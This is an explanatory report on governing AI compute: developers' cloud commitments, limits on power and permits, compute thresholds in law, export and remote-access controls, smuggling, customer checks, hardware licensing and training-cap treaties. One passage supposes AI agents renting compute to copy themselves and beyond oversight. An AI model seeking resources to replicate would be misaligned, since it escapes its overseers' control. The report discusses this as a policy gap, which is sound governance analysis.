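Anthropic's obligations had grown far beyond the original $50 billion by the time it filed to go public in October 2026. In an amended filing, it committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the companies deliver it.

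Larger totals in the press include more kinds of contract. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion in purchases from cloud companies, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Anthropic's customers have made far weaker commitments to Anthropic, and many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

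On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). Existing shareholders could also sell shares in the offering, and Anthropic does not receive the money from those sales.

Even if all $81 billion had gone to Anthropic, it would cover less than a third of the minimum payments to the three cloud companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that its spending is quadrupling every year. If that continued, $81 billion would last a little less than a year. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand before the sale, and its business was bringing in cash. Its compute and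 infrastructure costs fell relative to revenue, from about 200 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent a year later, as calculated in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

The new shareholders supplied money but gained little say over how Anthropic spends it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company controlled by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Shareholders who think Anthropic is buying too much compute can sell their shares or decline to buy more, but they can't outvote the founders.

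Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares with no votes. Some have influence in other ways, because they supply its machines, invest in it and lend to it. Amazon invested $5 billion in April 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft and Nvidia had promised up to $15 billion between them in November 2025, when Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Such a supplier would lose money in more than one way if Anthropic failed, so it has good reason to keep delivering. It can also decide whether to invest again, and on what conditions.

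Even before a developer goes public, investors can discipline it by buying fewer of its shares. In spring 2026 Axios cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for restraint.

### Electricity, land and local approval

A data centre also needs permission from organisations outside the AI industry. In the United States, the builder asks the local utility for a connection, and the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, the builder may have to wait for new ones and help pay for them. State regulators approve the terms on which utilities serve very large customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states. The city or county decides whether the land can be used for a data centre. Backup generators or an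 on-site power plant usually need an environmental permit.

Any of these bodies can refuse. In November 2024 FERC rejected an agreement that would have let an Amazon data centre beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania draw 480 megawatts directly from the plant, up from 300. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips at the end of 2025, the extra 180 megawatts could have run about 165,000 H100-equivalents. In June 2025 the plant's owner, Talen, still agreed to sell Amazon up to 1,920 megawatts, but through the public grid.

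Something similar happened in Arizona, where Tucson's city council voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the land for a data-centre development called Project Blue. The developer continued outside the city limits, and in December state regulators approved a contract to supply the project with 286 megawatts, about the average size of the five sites in Anthropic's buildout.

The utility AEP Ohio imposed a much larger restriction in March 2023, when it stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio. Requests for service eventually exceeded 30,000 megawatts. State regulators approved new terms in July 2025. For up to 12 years, a large new data centre must now pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. Requests then fell to about 13,000 megawatts.

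More than half of the demand in Ohio disappeared once builders had to pay to request power. Builders often approach several utilities about the same project, much as the engineer at the clothing retailer could request a generous AWS quota for free, so a utility's list of requests is a poor measure of how many data centres it is delaying. But the moratorium lasted more than two years, and serious builders in central Ohio had to wait or go elsewhere.

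This makes sites that already have power and permits valuable. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 all mined bitcoin, which also takes a lot of electricity, before they began building for AI companies. By working with several such firms, Anthropic and Fluidstack could develop sites in different regions at the same time instead of waiting for one company to obtain every connection.

Local opposition was growing in 2026 and had become an election issue. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* mentioned reports that less new capacity would open over the following year than the industry had expected. It also distinguished between capacity Anthropic has under contract and capacity that is powered, permitted and running. Contracted capacity can't run a model if the substation it needs isn't finished. Anthropic uses several cloud companies, which gives it more room for error than a smaller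 laboratory has.

The largest projects are the most exposed to such delays. The power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, if a utility took three years to build a transmission line, the largest data centre at the end would have about twelve times the capacity of the largest at the start.

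### Who can keep expanding?

Google has the strongest position, since it designs its own chips, owns more of them than anyone else and can take capacity back from its cloud business as contracts end. It still depends on TSMC and on memory makers. Meta and SpaceX also own large fleets. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on other companies for nearly all their machines, yet their compute has been growing faster than the industry's. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres. Anthropic would then depend less on the companies it rents from, but no less on chip makers and utilities.

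OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry only while there is compute for them to take from others. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that they start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the total triples:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. After that, they could grow little faster than the factories that supply them. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending every year, and that spending was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

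Most Chinese developers and companies that release open models face limits much sooner. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would need eight years to catch up, even if it quadrupled its compute every year while the rival only tripled its own.

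Such a developer can try to use its chips more efficiently. Scarcity gives its researchers a reason to take risks on methods that save compute, and they can copy ideas that larger companies have shown to work. But richer developers can copy ideas too, especially from open models, and they can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI expects these methods, together with training on the outputs of stronger models, to narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

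Low revenue is another obstacle, because developers borrow against what they expect to earn. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Hardware is also scarce. About 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

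This could change, since Chinese developers can rent machines abroad and China's chip makers may catch up. Epoch AI found no sign by April 2026 that the overall gap in compute had grown massively. But it thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy and domestic factories will take time to expand. Chinese developers can still add chips and sell cheaper models that many customers are happy to use, but for now they can't find lenders, suppliers and guarantors for a gigawatt of computing capacity.

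## What can governments see, refuse or cap?

Export controls are the most direct power any government now uses over AI compute, because refusing a licence can stop a sale. They keep many Chinese developers short of chips. Most other laws leave a company free to expand, but require it to report or take precautions once it has trained a very large model. Researchers and legislators have proposed much tighter limits, including chips that stop working without a licence and a treaty banning even training runs far smaller than those behind today's leading models.

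### Why chips are easier to govern than algorithms

Sastry and colleagues make the best-known case for compute governance, based on four properties of compute. It is *detectable*, because a large project needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is *excludable*, because a seller or a government can withhold a chip more easily than a published algorithm. It is *quantifiable*, because anyone can calculate the total from the number of chips a project used, their speed and how long they ran. And a few firms dominate the *supply chain*, so a government can affect developers around the world by regulating those firms.

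A government could use these properties to see what developers are doing, for example by requiring reports of large training runs or joining an international register of AI chips. It could steer compute towards beneficial research, spread it more widely across countries, or try to change the pace of the whole field. It could enforce rules through the hardware, for example by making a risky run impossible unless several parties approve it. Sastry and colleagues offer these as illustrations and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

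They also warn that monitoring a customer's chips could expose personal data or trade secrets, and that a register of chips would interest spies and thieves. Compute governance could also concentrate power, since an authority could refuse chips to critics or competitors as well as to reckless companies.

To limit these dangers, Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI. They would develop monitoring methods that protect privacy, and use compute controls only for risks that justify acting before harm occurs. Governments would regularly review which chips they control, and every control would limit the authority's discretion and require a fair procedure. The exemption for small-scale computing could leave out some dangerous models, because a narrow model, such as one built for military use, can be dangerous even if it needs little compute.

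### A training run measured against the law

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, roughly half its rate on 8-bit numbers, and the company achieves 40 per cent of that:

training FLOP = chips × FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $43 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The run passes that threshold after 29 days and uses about three times that amount in total.

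The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, they may have to give notice before training starts. They must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, and it can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the Act doesn't require a licence for the training run or the chips, so a company that cares little about European customers can keep expanding.

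Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends partly on which work is counted. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article. The European Act also counts other work meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁴ for synthetic data and 10²⁴ for fine-tuning, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵. That exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵, although the pretraining run alone would not.

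California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The 90-day run reaches only 31 per cent of that threshold. To cross it in the same time, the company would need about 32,000 H100s, less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Developers above the threshold must publish information about a new model before releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but it can't stop a training run.

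New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses similar thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

American politicians have also rejected or withdrawn rules of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have treated a large model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

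*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends thresholds as a filter for identifying models worth examining more closely. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and regulators can check the figure afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, and reaching 10²⁶ costs about $140 million. The article accepts that compute is only a rough measure of danger and that governments must update the thresholds as methods improve.

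These thresholds leave large gaps in monitoring expansion. They apply to one model at a time, so a company could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and never cross the European threshold, although together they would use nine times as much. They also do not count the compute that serves customers, so a developer could double the number of chips running an existing model without having to notify anyone under these thresholds.

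### What a licence can stop

American export controls apply to the hardware itself. A company that wants to send certain advanced chips to certain countries must first get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which can refuse. The bureau can also change its policy on which licences to refuse. In January 2026 it published a *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, under which it would consider some sales to China case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200 chip.

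For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they couldn't buy. American rules did not restrict access to controlled chips over the internet when Egan and Heim (2023) studied this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

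The rule measures compute in units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,840. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP:

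12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

If a Chinese-owned company rented the 10,000 H100s in the example from a data centre in Malaysia, it would exceed the threshold about thirteen times over. Splitting the chips between buildings might not bring it under the threshold, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

But the threshold measures how much compute the customer has at once, not how much it uses over time. A company renting 700 H100s for two years would stay below it, but at 40 per cent utilisation could use about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to cross the European threshold. The limit would still put that company far behind competitors that could do the same work in weeks.

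Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt from this part of the rule if the exporter reports the sales. The restriction on renting compute to Chinese companies does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

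Data centres that already served these customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. The government is accepting comments until 19 January, so it may still change the details.

| Rule | Trigger | Notice | Duties | Can the government forbid expansion? |
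|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP to develop one model | To the Commission, within two weeks | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | It can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, but does not license training |
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP for one model; more duties above $500 million revenue | Reports of safety incidents | Public information on models and risk management | No |
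| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Similar to California's | No |
| US export controls | Type of chip, destination and customer | Licence application | Checks on customers | Yes, by refusing a licence |

### Smuggled chips

The controls work only if an exporter knows, or can find out, where its chips will go. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang and Nvidia had long maintained that the company's most advanced chips were not being smuggled into China.

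Huang testified about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a customer of Nvidia. He learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

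Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026) and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Both statements could be true, because a manufacturer can obey the law and still lose track of a server after a distributor resells it.

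The testimony reveals a weakness in the idea that compute is excludable. Whoever physically holds a chip can keep others from using it, and that person may be a smuggler. Nvidia and the American government can refuse a buyer before a sale, but afterwards they depend on inspections, which the owner can resist. A no-sell list stops only future orders.

The admission doesn't reveal how many chips have reached China. If smuggling had ended the shortage there, Chinese developers would have much less reason to rent machines abroad. But *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, saying there were reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A large smuggled cluster would also be hard to hide. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, though, the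 10,000 H100s in the example would draw only about 11 megawatts, far less than a gigawatt campus, which would make them much harder to pick out from other industrial users. So the controls probably limit the size of Chinese projects more reliably than they keep chips out of China.

### Checking who rents the machines

Rented chips are easier to take back than sold ones. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time and already knows how much computing power each customer uses. They therefore oppose a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies. Such a ban would take business from American providers and push customers towards suppliers that the United States can't supervise.

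One proposal borrows know-your-customer checks from banking. A cloud provider would verify the identity of any customer whose use exceeded a threshold, keep records, look for fraud, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. The government could require the provider to refuse service to particular customers. Providers already record chip-hours for billing and can convert them into FLOP, so they could apply the threshold without inspecting anyone's code or data.

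A customer could try to avoid the checks by splitting its work among several providers. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the company in the example could rent a quarter of its 10,000 chips from each of four providers. Each would supply about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too little to require a report. Training one model across four clouds would be slow and awkward, but the company could also divide its smaller experiments among them. Egan and Heim want providers and the government to work together to prevent this and ask for official guidance on what competitors may share without breaking antitrust law.

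Companies that use their own chips, such as Google and Meta, could expand without passing a customer check unless the scheme also covered companies' own data centres. Egan and Heim suggest that it could cover them, but leave the question for further research.

Sastry and colleagues also consider AI systems that seek compute for themselves, for instance to make copies. They think providers should make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. The models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests failed such a check, but a scheme designed for frontier training would rarely check an agent. Thirty-two H100s running for a month at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a three-hundredth of the European threshold. To catch an agent renting that many chips, providers would have to check small customers too, which Sastry and colleagues wanted to avoid.

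The United States came close to adopting a version of this scheme. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those training large models with potentially dangerous abilities. It had not finished the rule a year later, when Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the reports. The remote-access rule of November 2026 revives part of the idea by requiring data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate whether companies from China or other embargoed countries own or control their customers. It covers a narrower set of customers and is meant to enforce export controls rather than to tell the government who is training frontier models.

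### Chips that report their location or need a licence to run

Better hardware could give sellers and governments some control over a chip after delivery. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location.

One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. The server measures how long this takes:

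maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because the signal would need at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back. A slow answer is harder to interpret, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in Beijing could rent a chip in Singapore over the internet, and the reported location would still be correct.

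A stricter design would require the chip to hold a valid digital licence. If the authority renewed licences every month, a smuggled chip would stop working, or slow down, within a month of the authority refusing to renew. Sastry and colleagues propose this kind of remote enforcement, and also discuss physical limits on the connections between chips. A small group of chips could then work together quickly enough to run a model, but nobody could join thousands of them into a cluster for training a frontier model.

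Remote enforcement would restore the power to exclude users, which a seller loses at delivery, but it would also let whoever controls it shut down other people's computers. A government could use it against a foreign hospital as easily as against a smuggler, and so could a hacker who stole the keys. Requiring several independent parties to approve a shutdown would make both kinds of abuse harder but slow the response to a real emergency.

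Remote checks on chips are not ready to replace inspectors. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues described these checks as being at an early stage and expected owners to find ways around them, for example by refusing to update the chip's built-in software. Features built only into new chips also would not cover the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025.

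### A treaty to cap training

A compute cap forbids a developer to use more than a set amount of computing power, whatever precautions it takes. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, have drafted an international agreement around such caps. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They expect this could take decades.

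The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the first limit, and anyone can download some of them. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would have no oversight.

A run on the 10,000 H100s in the example would need permission if it lasted longer than 42 minutes, and would reach the banned level in just under three days. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues propose a cap below the frontier to leave a margin for better training methods. They note that arms-control treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens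 of large warships.

A limit on total FLOP is hard to enforce if anyone can own a large cluster in secret. The draft therefore requires states to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. A developer could break the ban with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size, but only very slowly.

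States would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. An international technical body would have to approve each chip transfer in advance. To find hidden clusters, governments would combine records of sales and electricity use, intelligence, whistleblower reports and short-notice inspections.

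A developer planning a medium-sized run would first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP it would use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. They would also check that the developer used only training methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

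This gives the United States and China great power over everyone else's research. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need both governments' consent. Each government could also veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues justify this by pointing to the two countries' dominance in AI, and they allow for other powerful states to join them. But the arrangement is hard to reconcile with Sastry and colleagues' warning about concentrated power, especially since enforcement could go beyond sanctions to disrupting a country's AI projects.

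Scher and colleagues respond to several objections. They argue against waiting until AI is more dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and by then there would be more chips to find. They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Tracking only new chips would be easier than finding old ones, but the chips already sold could be enough to train a dangerous model.

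The draft's most controversial provision bans some research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues argue that a FLOP limit would become less effective as researchers found ways to build more capable systems with less computation, so governments would have to restrict that research too. Checking compliance would mean interviewing scientists and encouraging their colleagues to report violations. Inspectors would find it much harder to establish what a researcher has worked out with pen and paper than to count chips.

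The caps would also allow a lot of expansion. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, so companies could still use their declared chips to run existing models. A developer could run ten times as many copies of a model in monitored facilities without breaking the training limits. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would need to control inference too if a model were already dangerous to run, and that this would be more intrusive.

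In late 2025, they believed their plan would work technically if states adopted it soon, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. They therefore suggested starting with confidence-building measures and moving towards the full agreement in stages.

### Banning a capability instead

Some legislators want to ban superintelligence, defining it by what it could do. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to do this but had not yet released its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

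The bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The summary contains no limit on FLOPs or the number of chips. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty".

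The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency sets safety rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the pause as a way to hold companies to their promises to stop if they could not develop models safely.

Unlike a compute cap, a ban on capabilities would apply to a dangerous model however little compute the developer used, but it is harder to apply before training. The company with 10,000 H100s can calculate that its run will use 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a regulator can check the calculation. Neither can know in advance whether the finished model will match people across "a broad range" of tasks. Some current models might already qualify, depending on which tasks the agency chose. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities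 directly, and use FLOP only because nobody can predict capabilities well enough.

Governments could combine the two approaches, using a compute threshold to identify the runs that need permission and then tests of the model to decide whether the developer may continue. The agency in the bill would monitor models at every stage of development, so it might use compute to decide where to look first, even though the summary doesn't mention compute.

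The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill with a similar aim, using a draft from ControlAI, a group that warns superintelligence could cause human extinction. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

Sanders had also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would halt the construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. City councils can already block individual projects in this way. AI developers could still rent existing machines from other companies or move chips between projects, as OpenAI did when it closed Sora.

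## Does control over compute still decide which systems improve?

A freeze on new data centres would still leave developers free to get more out of the chips they have. Limits on compute rest on the assumption that whoever controls the chips controls progress, and better methods weaken that link. Researchers express the effect as a product:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

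Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method gets from a given amount of compute. Suppose it doubles every year and a law caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP. After three years, a run at the cap achieves what 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have achieved at the start. To keep the cap equally strict, the government would have to halve it every year.

### How fast methods improve

The rate at which training becomes more efficient is very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 2 to 22 months. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, which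 multiply to a 44-fold gain in six years.

Other figures are much higher. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty on training caps, estimates gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What a 10²⁵ FLOP run is worth after three years |
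|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9× | 6.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 study, central estimate | 2.8× | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2024 study, full range | 1.5× to 64× | 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10³⁰ |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | 10× | 10²⁸ |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 4.1 × 10²⁸ to 2.2 × 10³⁰ |

MIRI's figure is high partly because it tracks the model that reaches a given capability with the least compute, even if other models reached that capability long before, and latecomers can copy earlier work. For pretraining at the frontier, roughly threefold a year is a reasonable central estimate. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found works out at about 2.3-fold a year, and *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a guess of somewhat less than threefold. At threefold a year, a training run at the European threshold in just over two years would match a run at the Californian threshold today.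 But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

Efficiency also depends on compute, which complicates the formula, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarises experiments by MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to such methods. A cap on compute would therefore also reduce the benefit of new methods.

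Davidson uses invented numbers to show how to estimate how much a compute cap would reduce efficiency gains. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, methods have improved 3.3-fold. Under a cap, the company would have to use its new methods at 10²⁵ FLOP, where they might match only what the old methods could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. Over three years, that compounds to 16-fold instead of 37-fold. Davidson guesses that the real difference is small, in which case a cap would slow efficiency gains without stopping them.

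### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its *loss* is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so it falls as the predictions improve. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss is 1.39, and at one half it is 0.69. A larger training run lowers the loss, but so do better methods and data.

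*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to have a shared measure of progress and accepted that competitors would learn how far OpenAI had progressed.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of four to ten.

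Growth in compute alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold faster fall in loss. Suppose every doubling of compute lowers the loss by the same amount, and OpenAI had been doubling the compute for its pretraining runs once a year. A fall seven times as fast would require seven doublings a year, a 128-fold increase. OpenAI planned only to triple its spending on compute in 2026. It could increase pretraining compute faster by moving chips from other work, but not for long, so better methods or data probably contributed.

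The improvements needn't have come from recent discoveries. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, the company fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then trained larger models with compute it already had. If so, losses should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research. The losses aren't enough to tell whether this account is right, because they don't show how much compute went into each model.

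The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. According to Techkoll, Anthropic has since published its own losses, which also seem to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly.

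The acceleration also hasn't shown up in broad measures of what finished models can do. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index of capabilities nor METR's has a matching break. One reason may be that loss leaves out everything after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit on pretraining would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

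Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a FLOP cap, such a limit wouldn't loosen as pretraining methods improved. But developers could still improve a model after pretraining.

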